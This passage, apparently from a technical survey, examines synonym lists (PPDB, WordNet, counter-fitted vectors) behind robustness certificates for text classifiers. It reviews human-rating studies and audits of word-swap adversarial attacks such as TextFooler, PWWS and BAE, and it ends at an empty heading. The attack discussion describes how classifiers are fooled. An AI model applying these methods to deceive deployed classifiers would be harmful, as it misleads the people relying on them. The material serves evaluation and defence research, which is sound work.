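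The relation labels address this problem. For each pair (e₁, e₂), PPDB 2.0 gives predicted probabilities for the following relations, except that it gives only one of the two entailment directions:

- **Equivalence:** each phrase entails the other, as with "distant" and "remote".
- **ForwardEntailment:** e₁ entails e₂, as "heroin" entails "drug".
- **ReverseEntailment:** e₂ entails e₁, which is the same pair in the opposite order.
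- **Exclusion:** the two cannot both apply, as with "close" and "open".
- **OtherRelated:** they share a topic but neither entails the other, as with "swim" and "water".
- **Independent:** they are unrelated, as with "car" and "family".

Someone building a certificate would normally start with the Equivalence pairs. Whether to add the entailment pairs depends on the task. Replacing "heroin" with "drug" in a news report probably leaves its topic unchanged, so a topic classifier should give both versions the same label. If the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the same swap can change the correct answer. The direction of the swap also matters, because "he took heroin" implies "he took a drug", but not the reverse.

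The labels are predictions, and some are wrong. Pavlick, Bos and colleagues tested their program on pairs from a collection of simple sentences, where only 8% of the pairs were true equivalents. It labelled 523 pairs as equivalent, and human annotators agreed on 368 of them. Of the others, 83 were entailments, 48 were related in some other way, 15 were unrelated and 9 were exclusions. Keeping only the pairs labelled equivalent therefore removes nearly all the opposites, but about 30% of the remaining pairs aren't equivalents. The program also missed 17% of the true equivalents. These figures might differ for film reviews, which use a richer vocabulary.

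### A certified set built from PPDB

Huang and colleagues took their synonym pairs from PPDB and filtered them with fine-grained part-of-speech tags from spaCy, an open-source language-processing program. Fine-grained tags distinguish forms of the same part of speech, such as singular and plural nouns or present and past verbs. If both words must have the same tag, "provides" can become "gives" but not "gave". Huang and colleagues mention no size tier, minimum score or relation label, so readers can't rebuild the list exactly from the description.

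They applied the list to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. For any test sentence, the perturbation space held at most 49 texts with one swap allowed, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. These counts include the original, so no sentence had more than 48 possible single swaps.

The counts also imply that the alternatives are very unevenly distributed. If 48 alternatives were spread over 24 words, two for each, there would be 1,104 ways to make exactly two swaps. The sentence with 48 alternatives can have at most 674 − 49 = 625. Let nᵢ be the number of alternatives for word i. The number of texts with exactly two swaps is

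(48² − Σ nᵢ²) / 2

If the words in a sentence have 48 alternatives in total, and word i has nᵢ of them, there are (48² − Σ nᵢ²)/2 ways to replace exactly two words. This number can be 625 or less only if Σ nᵢ² is at least 1,054. Since Σ nᵢ² is at most 48 times the largest nᵢ, one word must have at least 22 alternatives. A synonym list can therefore give a sentence a modest total number of alternatives and still allow a great many for a single word, so it's worth checking the longest substitution sets by hand.

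One swap that passed the filter changed a prediction from positive to negative. The original sentence praised a film as the kind of romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", and the swap replaced "provides" with "gives". The new sentence is slightly awkward, but most readers would understand it the same way, so this looks like a real weakness in the classifier.

The other swap changes "fails loudly" to "fails aloud". "Aloud" describes something that people say or read so that others can hear it, and a film's concept can't fail in that way. A tag filter can't reject the swap because both words are adverbs. Equivalence labels might not reject it either, since the two words are close in meaning out of context. A language model would be more likely to reject it because "fails aloud" is a rare combination.

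A poor pair can also make the proof harder as the swap budget grows. Huang and colleagues represent a text as the sequence of its word vectors. Call this z, and let d be the change in z that a given swap causes. For a budget of δ swaps, they take the original z and the point z + δd for every single swap on the list, and certify the whole region between these points. This region contains every text with up to δ swaps. With a budget of two, for example, swaps d₁ and d₂ together give

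z + d₁ + d₂ = ½(z + 2d₁) + ½(z + 2d₂)

which is halfway between two of the points. The method needs only the list of single swaps, however many combinations there are. But with a budget of three, the region also contains a point three times as far from "loudly" as "aloud" is, and the proof has to cover it although it matches no text. Pairs whose vectors lie far apart can therefore cause the proof to fail even when every actual rewrite gets the right label.

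Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with counter-fitted vectors as the input to the network, and the method verified substantially more sentences. This changed how the network represented words, but PPDB still determined which swaps were allowed. When a paper says its certificate "uses counter-fitted vectors", readers should check whether the researchers used them to choose the synonyms or only to represent the words.

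Later certificates, such as those of Ye and colleagues and Bouri and colleagues, often use word vectors to choose the synonyms too. PPDB then affects the list only if the vectors are counter-fitted.

The name of a method doesn't identify its synonym list either. Ye and colleagues use Huang and colleagues' method as a baseline, but the only synonym sets they describe are their own, built from counter-fitted vectors. The baseline result therefore appears to apply to those sets and not to the PPDB list with its tag filter.

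### The three sources side by side

| | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | PPDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a synonym | a word whose vector is close enough | a word in the same synset | a word or phrase with a shared translation |
| Sensitivity to context | none, unless a language model filters the list | separates senses, if a program identifies the right one | matches syntactic category; doesn't separate senses |
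| Multiword entries | none in the recipes described | some, such as "red tape" | far more than single-word entries |
| Typical set size | up to 8 alternatives per word for Jia and colleagues; no limit for Ye and colleagues | often very small: for "recommend", 1 alternative from the sense in use and 3 from the union | at most 48 alternatives per SST sentence for Huang and colleagues, but at least 22 for one word |
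| Characteristic error | a related word, such as "afford" for "expensive" | a synonym of another sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" | a more specific or general word, such as "strawberries" for "berries", or an accident of translation, such as "embayments" |

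## Asking human readers whether the swaps are valid

Every method of building a substitution set described so far lets in some bad swaps, such as "aloud" for "loudly" or "urge" for "recommend". The most direct way to measure how common they are is to ask people whether swaps are valid. Researchers have mostly done this with texts altered by attacks. Their estimates of the share that are valid range from under 5% to over 90%, and much of that gap comes from differences in what they asked.

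### What to show and what to ask

Showing raters a pair of words without context takes the least work, and one answer covers every place where the list allows the swap. But the rater has to imagine a sentence, and may imagine one that suits the pair. A few words of context show which sense the writer meant. A full text also lets the rater judge several swaps together. Testing whether the swaps preserve the label requires a passage long enough to classify.

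The wording of the question matters too. Earlier studies often asked raters how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this makes an attack's swaps seem more valid than they are, because two passages that share nearly all their words look similar even when one changed word alters the meaning. They instead asked raters how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

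To test whether a swap preserves the label, the researcher shows raters the altered text alone, since a rater who sees the original can simply copy its label. The researcher also has to include some unaltered texts. People sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels even when no words have changed, and without this baseline the researcher would wrongly attribute that disagreement to the swaps. To test grammar, raters need to see the original beside the altered text, because many reviews already contain errors and raters must be able to tell whether the swap introduced one.

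Raters also need checking. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) mixed control pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" with the real ones. In a first run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They had apparently judged whether both words fitted the same slot, so the researchers had to add a note explaining the question. Even careful raters disagree. Morris and colleagues collected ten answers per text on a five-point scale, and on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular answer, so a single rating of a single text is weak evidence.

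### The favourable result behind the certificates

Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 film reviews that their genetic attack had altered, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The study has no baseline for unaltered reviews, but agreement on those can't have been above 100%, so the swaps lowered agreement by at most 7.7 percentage points.

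The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the perceived difference small, though the average rating of 2.23 is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

When Jia and colleagues chose the substitution sets for their certificate, they cited this study as evidence that the swaps keep the label and leave the text similar. But the attack in the study changed 14.7% of the words in a review on average and never more than 20%. The certificate also covers reviews in which every word with a listed neighbour has changed, and the volunteers saw no reviews like that.

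Morris and colleagues asked raters their stricter question about the same genetic attack and about TextFooler, a later attack that also draws on counter-fitted vectors. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and raters scored whether the meaning survived from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both well below the 4 ("Agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid swap.

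The two sets of ratings for the genetic attack differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. A score of 2.23 lies 59% of the way from "very different" to "very similar", and 2.70 lies 43% of the way from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Raters in both studies were lukewarm. Alzantot and colleagues could report a success mainly because of the answers to the label question.

Morris and colleagues then looked for swaps that people do accept. Raters who saw only the word pairs accepted the swaps, on average, once the counter-fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This is slightly stricter than the distance limit in Jia and colleagues' recipe, and looks much stricter than Ye and colleagues' cosine of 0.8. Morris and colleagues added this limit to TextFooler, along with a limit on sentence similarity and a grammar checker. Average ratings on three sets of reviews rose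 to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack's success rate fell from at least 85% to at most 14%.

Hauser and colleagues point out that a similarity cut-off of 0.9 also discards many swaps that their own raters accepted.

### Single swaps, with and without context

Hauser and colleagues rated single swaps from four attacks on BERT, a language model often adapted for classification. TextFooler takes its swaps from counter-fitted neighbours and PWWS takes them from WordNet synonyms, both described earlier. BERT-Attack and BAE hide a word and use a language model to fill the gap. The attacks made these swaps in news articles and Yelp reviews of businesses.

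For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs shown without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 pairs shown in an 11-word window of text. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "Somewhat Agree" that the swap preserves the meaning.

| Attack | Average, bare pair | Rated above 5 | Average, in context | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
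| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

Out of context, the WordNet swaps score about as well as the counter-fitted ones, but in context the WordNet scores drop by more than a point. Hauser and colleagues suggest that WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word in a way that doesn't suit the sentence, which fits the wrong-sense problem that Chiang and Lee found. The pairs shown in context were different and had fewer raters, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that testing word pairs without context overstates the validity of a WordNet list.

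These figures don't measure the quality of a certificate's synonym list. TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word and accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the certified sets built from the same kind of vectors are much more restrictive.

Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many whole texts were valid, counting a text as valid only if every swap in it was. If a share p of swaps is valid, a text with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ. With p = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack makes, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

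The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They think the estimates are still optimistic, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to say that the meaning survived. The rule is also very strict, since a text fails if one word in ten is doubtful. Many of these texts would pass if the standard were that the label stays the same.

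### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The largest of these studies is by Dyrmishi and colleagues. They ran nine word-swapping attacks on classifiers trained on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and kept texts of up to 50 words. They recruited 378 adults, 200 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and the rest mainly through social media and university networks. Together they judged over 3,000 texts. About a third of the participants were native or bilingual speakers of English, but label agreement hardly varied with language skill.

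Each participant worked through three parts:

1. Five altered and five unaltered texts, shown one at a time. For each, the participant gave the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a computer had altered it.
2. Four more altered texts, with the number of changed words given. The participant had to pick out the changed words.
3. The same four texts beside their originals. The participant said whether the changes had added grammar errors and whether they had kept the meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

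Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. The swaps account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts, since participants would have disagreed with about 11% of the labels anyway.

Those 17 points are a drop in agreement, not the share of texts that lost their label. Suppose the swaps turned some texts into clear examples of the opposite class, which readers recognised as reliably as the originals. Agreement with the original label would fall from 89% to 11% on those texts, and they would have to make up 22% of the total to produce the drop. If the swaps instead left some texts so muddled that readers had to guess, agreement on those would fall only to 50%, and they would have to make up 44%. The swaps probably had both effects.

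The results vary widely between attacks. The table omits two of the nine, IGA and Kuleshov, which scored 87.5% and 86.8% on the label. FGA is the version of the genetic attack that follows Jia and colleagues' recipe, so its swaps are the closest to a certified set. PSO takes its swaps from a database that breaks words into units of meaning, while CLARE and BAE use a language model to propose words.

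| Attack | Source of the swaps | Expected label | Meaning kept (1–4) | Grammar errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| FGA | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| BERTAttack | language model | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PSO | units of meaning | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 1.7 | 29.0% |
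| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 1.7 | 16.4% |

FGA's 84.2% is less than five points below the originals, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. That is good news for certificates that use this kind of list, but the evidence is thin. The figure comes from 101 ratings, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true drop may be anywhere from zero to around 12 points.

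FGA also did much worse by the other two standards. Its average meaning score of 2.67 was the best of the nine attacks but falls between "Somehow" and "Almost" on the scale. Readers saw added grammar errors in about a third of its texts. Those two results rest on only 58 ratings, but they give little support to the claim that a certificate covers texts "with the same meaning", even if the label usually stays the same.

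In the table, attacks that added fewer grammar errors (last column) tended to have lower label agreement. CLARE and BAE added the fewest errors and had the lowest agreement, barely above 50%. A word and its opposite are often both grammatical in the same sentence, so checking grammar can't replace checking the label.

The grammar answers from the first part of the questionnaire are harder to use. According to the published results, readers who saw grammar errors in a text were less likely to think a computer had altered it, and readers saw fewer errors as more words changed. CLARE also comes out worst in this part, though readers who saw the originals rated it best. The question asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so a "yes" means no errors. Reversing the answers would remove all three oddities, so a coding mistake seems at least possible. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the figures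 for added errors, which came from a separate question.

Readers suspected a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals. FGA had the lowest rate of any attack, at about 47%. The attacks therefore often produce texts that people find unnatural, but suspicion alone doesn't show that a swap is invalid, because an odd sentence can keep its label and meaning.

The table can't be read as a ranking of synonym sources, with counter-fitted vectors first, WordNet second and language models last, because the attacks differ in too many other ways. FGA could change at most 20% of the words, while the study included texts from most of the other attacks with up to 40% changed. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried to sample evenly across levels of change, so heavily altered texts may be more common in the study than in the attacks' ordinary output. FGA filters its swaps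 with a language model and TextFooler with a measure of sentence similarity, while PWWS has no filter. A fair comparison would run the same search method on each synonym source, with the same filters and the same limit on changed words.

### Swaps chosen because they fool a model

All these studies also share a selection bias, because an attack tries many swaps and keeps those that push the classifier towards the wrong label. A good classifier should react to a swap that really changes the sentiment, so the search is more likely to keep label-changing swaps than harmless ones. The attack's output will therefore look worse than the list it draws from.

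The clearest evidence comes from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether people choose better swaps than programs do. The researchers asked 43 crowdworkers to change single words in film reviews until a classifier got the sentiment wrong, while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change and succeeded with 48.8% of 170 reviews. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same reviews, and separate raters scored the sentiment of every result from 1 to 5.

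Mozes and colleagues had raters score the failed attempts too, which shows the effect of selection. The genetic attack here is again the FGA version.

| Who chose the swaps | Sentiment kept when the classifier was fooled | Sentiment kept when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |

TextFooler kept the sentiment in 93% of its successful attacks and PSO in 82%, but the two had only one failed attack between them, too few to compare successes with failures. The percentages leave out texts whose average score was exactly 3, the middle of the scale. These texts were probably the most ambiguous, so the real shares may be somewhat lower.

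The genetic attack succeeded on 38.2% of the reviews. Weighting its figures for successful and failed attempts by that rate gives about 93% for all its texts, compared with 86% for the successes alone. The number of swaps doesn't explain the gap, because among texts that kept their sentiment, the failed attempts had 14.0% of their words changed and the successes had 6.9%.

The selection of swaps may not be the whole explanation, though. Failed attempts may also have started from clearer reviews, since strong wording makes a review easy for people to classify and makes the classifier's prediction hard to flip.

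Hauser and colleagues found evidence of the same selection in the words themselves. In the Yelp training data, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 4,240 times, and their replacements a median of 19 times. The original words were relatively more common in reviews of the correct class 73% of the time, compared with 45% for the replacements. The attack tended to choose rare words and words associated with the other label, which a random draw from the same neighbours would be much less likely to do.

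Selection can be even stronger when the target is hard to fool. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges decided that 7% of the attacked texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist them, so mild changes may have failed and dropped out of the sample. The attack also deletes words and takes replacements from a language model, so these results are weak evidence about synonym lists. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of altered instructions to language models, reports a favourable result. Its researchers tuned each attack to preserve meaning, and five volunteers then found at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable.

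None of these numbers shows what share of the texts in a perturbation space is valid. For FGA's swaps, the share is probably higher than 84.2% when only a few words change. But a certificate also covers the texts an attack would pick, so label-changing texts matter even if they are rare.

The studies above showed readers texts from attacks, which also come from the wrong reviews for judging what the certificates promise. No attack can succeed inside a certified space, so every successful attack that keeps to the certified list starts from a review without a certificate. To judge the certificates, a researcher would have to show readers random texts from the spaces of certified reviews.

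### From one swap to fifteen

Certificates without a swap budget raise the question of what happens when many words change at once. A simple calculation shows why a list that looks good one swap at a time may not be good enough. Suppose that each swap keeps the label with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Then a text with 15 swaps keeps its label with probability

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

An attack can realistically change 15 words in a review. One successful attack that Jia and colleagues describe changed that many, including three that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

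Alzantot and colleagues' favourable result raises a similar worry about larger numbers of swaps. They limited reviews to 100 words, so changing 14.7% of the words on average means up to about 15 swaps. Under the same assumption, 92.3% agreement after 15 swaps requires each swap to keep the label about 99.5% of the time. At that rate, only 61% of labels would stay the same after 100 swaps.

The requirement is even harder to meet because a certificate covers every text in the space. A text with 15 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has 120 possible single swaps. If each swap is independently harmless with probability 0.95, the chance that all 120 are harmless is about 0.2%. At 0.995, it is about 55%. The space would therefore often contain a label-changing text even when nearly every swap is harmless.

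Independence is a poor assumption for labels, however. A review usually signals its sentiment in several places, and one bad swap leaves the other signals intact. Mozes and colleagues print a review that calls a film "one of the dullest movies" its writer has seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the phrase, but raters still gave the review the most negative score possible. In a text like this, the label depends on several signals together, so the first few bad swaps may have no effect, and the label may then change once enough signals have changed. Fewer bad swaps may be enough in a short text, which has fewer signals.

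Multiplying the probabilities makes more sense for judging whether the meaning is preserved, because each bad swap damages the meaning wherever it occurs. In the same review, "neatest" changed what the writer claimed about the film even though the label stayed the same.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and label agreement. This doesn't refute the calculation, because the number of swaps is confounded with their strength. Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so a text with two swaps needed only two because both were strong, while a text with 15 may have needed many weak ones. The result therefore doesn't show that adding swaps to a given text is harmless. As more words changed, the meaning did become less clear and less close to the original. Mozes and colleagues also found that texts with more swaps read less naturally,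 with a correlation of −0.31.

Researchers could test the swaps directly by taking a fixed set of reviews, replacing 5%, 20%, 50% and then all of the replaceable words with synonyms drawn at random from the certified list, and asking readers to label the reviews at each step. If agreement is near 88%, about 450 ratings per step would reduce the margin of error to three percentage points.

### Letting a language model judge

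Collecting that many ratings costs money, and researchers increasingly use a language model instead. *LBA* (2026), which introduces a new attack, cites studies in which ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated well with human ones. Its researchers still had people evaluate 50 texts for each attack and dataset to check the results directly.

Model judges and people can agree on average but still disagree on difficult texts. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) examines model judges that decide whether an edit has changed a text's label. In one example, a language model tried to turn a baseball report into business news by inserting phrases such as "stock market". A person who recognises the pitcher's name may ignore the insertions, but other readers may rely on them, and a model judge may try to reconcile the two topics. People and models can therefore make different mistakes on the same text, and altered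 texts are especially likely to contain such conflicting signals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests model judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks meant to draw harmful answers out of language models. Such judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets, but they did only slightly better than chance on the attacked samples. Judging a synonym swap is a different and perhaps easier task, but a researcher who wants a model to rate swaps should still first compare it with human readers on swapped texts, including enough label-changing ones to see whether the model catches them.

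## Checking a synonym set with dictionaries and automatic filters

A program can check every entry on a long synonym list, which has too many for people to rate. It can also sort the bad entries by type, which shows what kind of repair the list needs. Chiang and Lee did this for the swaps that attacks make by comparing them with WordNet. They then tested whether the filters used in attacks could have caught the bad swaps.

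### What the audit counted

Their first sample came from AG News, a collection of news items sorted into four topics. The WordNet attack PWWS had altered 4,140 of these items to fool a BERT classifier, replacing 26,600 words in all. For each one, a program guessed the sense of the original word from its sentence, and Chiang and Lee looked up where the replacement stood in WordNet:

- 20.2% were sense-matched synonyms.
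- 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense.
- About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense or a noun made from a verb.

In one item, the attack changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos". WordNet pairs "world" with "cosmos" in the sense of everything that exists, but the writer meant the planet. The attack also changed "blood" to "lineage" where the same item mentions a scientist who analysed a politician's blood.

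An appendix gives a slightly different breakdown of the same 26,600 swaps, with 16.2% sense-matched, 73.2% from another sense and 6.7% that fit no category. Chiang and Lee don't explain the difference, but it hardly affects the conclusion.

The program that guesses the senses is a bigger worry, because they give no accuracy figure for it. If it is right only 70% of the time for every type of swap, at least 70% of the true matches would still count as matches. The true share of matches could then be at most 20.2% / 0.7, or about 29%, so most of the swaps would still use the wrong sense.

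Chiang and Lee next looked at the candidates an attack chooses from. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News and listed 30 candidates for each, from three sources. The first source was the words with the nearest counter-fitted vectors. The other two were BERT's top predictions for the position, one with the original word hidden and one with it visible. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

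| Source | Sense-matched | Wrong sense | Antonyms | Word forms | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted vectors did best, with one sense-matched synonym per 136 candidates. Their neighbours for "team", in a headline about a private space launch, include "squad" and "group" but also "computers", "appliance" and "chore".

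### How far to trust WordNet as the standard

The figure of 27.22 counts words that WordNet doesn't link to the original, but readers might accept some of them. Chiang and Lee treat a WordNet link as the minimum for a valid swap and acknowledge that no human judged the remaining words.

Human ratings suggest that this standard is too strict. Raters in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context. Chiang and Lee found that only 9% of TextFooler's swaps on AG News were WordNet synonyms of any sense or other forms of the original word. The samples differ, but readers probably accept quite a few words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms.

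WordNet also has large gaps. Zheng and Shani (*Conceptizer*, 2026) needed sets of interchangeable words for training language models, and looked up 172,925 nouns, verbs and adjectives from educational web pages. WordNet had single-word synonyms for 20.7% of them. Those words made up 31.4% of the occurrences collected, but the sample kept at most 25 occurrences per word, so common words count for less than in ordinary text. If a word has no listed synonym, every neighbour that isn't a form of it or an antonym falls under "none of these", even if it is a good synonym.

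Word endings may have added to the count. WordNet lists "define" but not "defines", so Chiang and Lee reduced BERT's candidates to their base forms before looking them up. They don't describe doing this for the counter-fitted neighbours. If they skipped it, "defines" as a replacement for "sets" counted as none of these, while "define" counted as a synonym even though it doesn't fit the sentence. Both words are on their printed list of neighbours.

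Even synonyms that people wrote for a particular sentence can leave out the words readers like best. In *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) asked 21 colleagues to pick the most suitable replacement for a marked word from options supplied by a human-written benchmark and two programs. The benchmark's word got 25.4% of the answers, and the word from the researchers' own program got 61.9%. When the original word was hidden, the two got about equal shares. The most suitable word may not have the same meaning as the original, so this is only indirect evidence about synonyms. In *Quantifying True Robustness*, Burger (2025) argues more generally that a fixed thesaurus avoids arguments about similarity scores but raises the question of why it includes certain words.

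The audit also used longer lists than the certificates do, with 30 neighbours per word where Jia and colleagues take at most 8. The nearest 8 should be better than the next 22, but the 30 contain only 2.78 synonyms and word forms on average. Even if all of these were among the nearest 8, the other 5.2 or so would have no WordNet link to the original word. This calculation assumes that each word has 8 neighbours within the distance limit, and many have fewer.

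Finally, the sample contains only words that an attack changed, about 9 of the 39 in a typical item. A certificate without a swap budget covers every word that has a substitute. The unchanged words may have better or worse substitutes than the sampled ones, and the audit can't show which.

The audit therefore shows that a list of counter-fitted neighbours is very different from a thesaurus, but not that over 90% of its swaps are invalid. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, still accepts every counter-fitted neighbour above a cosine threshold. For words without a vector, it uses BERT's predictions, which contained even fewer synonyms in the audit.

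### Three filters tested

Attacks usually filter candidate synonyms before using them, so a poor synonym set could still produce good swaps if the filters removed the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested three of these filters.

The simplest filter keeps a candidate if the similarity between its vector and the original word's is above a threshold. The filter's precision is the share of kept words that are sense-matched, and its recall is the share of sense-matched words that it keeps. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing when half the candidates are sense-matched.

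Chiang and Lee measured how well the filter separates sense-matched synonyms from each type of bad candidate:

| Bad candidates | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The result for word forms is worse than guessing because two forms of one word, such as "market" and "marketed", tend to have closer vectors than two real synonyms do. A higher threshold therefore tends to remove synonyms before it removes word forms. The 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms may overstate how well the filter works, because these synonyms outnumber sense-matched ones by more than four to one among the 30 neighbours.

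The excellent result for antonyms is partly circular. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, and Mrkšić and colleagues had already used WordNet's antonyms to push the vectors of opposite words apart. The filter may do much worse on opposites that WordNet doesn't list.

Another common filter uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns a whole passage into one vector. The attack rejects an altered text if its vector is too far from the original's. To test this filter, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per news item, using one type of replacement at a time, and compared 15-word windows around the swaps. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad swaps overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Comparing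 whole texts worked even less well, because the unchanged words raised every score.

Two encoders tuned only on sentence pairs with similarity scores were better at recognising antonyms, though Chiang and Lee report that one of them still couldn't separate the right sense of a word from the wrong one very well. A larger general-purpose encoder didn't solve the problem. An encoder's training data seems to matter more here than its size.

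The third filter was LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always breaks the grammar. They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. It accepted "IBM to hires even more new workers". If each report corresponds to one altered verb, the checker catches about 22% of the altered verbs, so a filter that tests one swap at a time would miss the rest.

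### What the repairs cost

Morris and colleagues made a stricter version of TextFooler by tightening its filters, with a cosine threshold of 0.9. In Chiang and Lee's count on AG News, the share of swaps with no WordNet link fell from 90.9% to 42.9%, and the share of sense-matched synonyms rose from 0.8% to 4.3%. But the share of swaps that replaced a word with another form of itself rose from 5.0% to 43.2%, which produced phrases such as "turmoil in world oil marketed".

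Word forms rarely change a label, so a certificate can reasonably cover them. But they make a substitution set look richer than it is, as when a set of three words contains only "market", "markets" and "marketed", with no real synonyms.

A program can remove them fairly easily by dropping any candidate with the same base form as the original and requiring both words to have the same part of speech. TextFooler and its stricter version check the part of speech but let nouns and verbs replace each other, which is how "marketed" was accepted. Fine-grained part-of-speech tags, like those Huang and colleagues used, are stricter, but they also reject some good swaps, such as "merchandise" for "goods". "Taxation" for "tax" passes both the base-form and part-of-speech checks, since both are singular nouns with their own dictionary entries.

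Removing wrong-sense synonyms requires identifying the sense of each word. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) collects language models' scores on this task, including 73.3 for GPT-3.5, 70.4% for GPT-4 and 83.2 for GPT-4o. The studies used different tests and dictionaries, so the scores can't be used to rank the models. No standard result had appeared for the Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 models, which may well do better. *Inspicio* (2026), summarising similar studies, reports that the best systems tested still trail expert annotators and make mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

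When a certificate depends on many words at once, an accuracy of 83% per word can still make at least one error likely. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of ten words right is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%.

Chiang and Lee didn't test a language-model filter like the one Jia and colleagues used. Such a filter should reject "oil marketed", but it can accept antonyms that read fluently. When Vladika and colleagues used a language model to propose replacements, some were antonyms or wrong word forms, even though the model was given the original sentence, so they had to add a check against WordNet.

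### Synonyms chosen by large language models

A large language model can take sense, grammar and idiom into account together. Several recent projects use one to build synonym sets for training other language models, not for certificates. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) compares WordNet's synonyms with ones that a small Llama model proposes based on the sentence. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) start with a model's 100 most likely words for a position, then narrow them down with either of two methods. One keeps words with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between context-dependent vectors. The other has a language model choose. People only spot-checked the resulting sets.

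Zheng and Shani take candidate synonyms from WordNet and two language models, only one of which is given the sentence. A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, then reads the sentence and keeps the candidates that preserve its meaning and grammatical form. It can also add up to two words of its own. For "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips", it kept 3 of 43 candidates. It rejected "security", which it accepted in 22 of the 25 sentences with "safety" that Zheng and Shani collected. A fixed thesaurus or a single vector per word would give "safety" the same synonyms in every sentence.

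The judge's answers vary, however, so Zheng and Shani ran it three times for every sentence. In the sunscreen example, "protection" got three votes, "prevention" two and "care" one. The substitution set then depends on the voting rule:

- Unanimous: {safety, protection}
- Majority: {safety, protection, prevention}
- Any vote: {safety, protection, prevention, care}

Zheng and Shani use the last rule because a single run can miss a borderline synonym. The three sets are nested, so a certificate for the largest also covers the other two. The votes don't seem to match quality very closely. "Sun prevention tips" got more votes than "sun care tips", which is arguably more natural.

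Anyone using such a judge for a certificate would have to run it once, freeze the list and publish it, since a later run could give a different list and so change what the certificate promises. They would also need to measure the judge's accuracy. Zheng and Shani give examples of mistakes, including the non-word "safeguat", but no error rate, and they note that stronger models than theirs exist.

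### Which filters leave the sets independent

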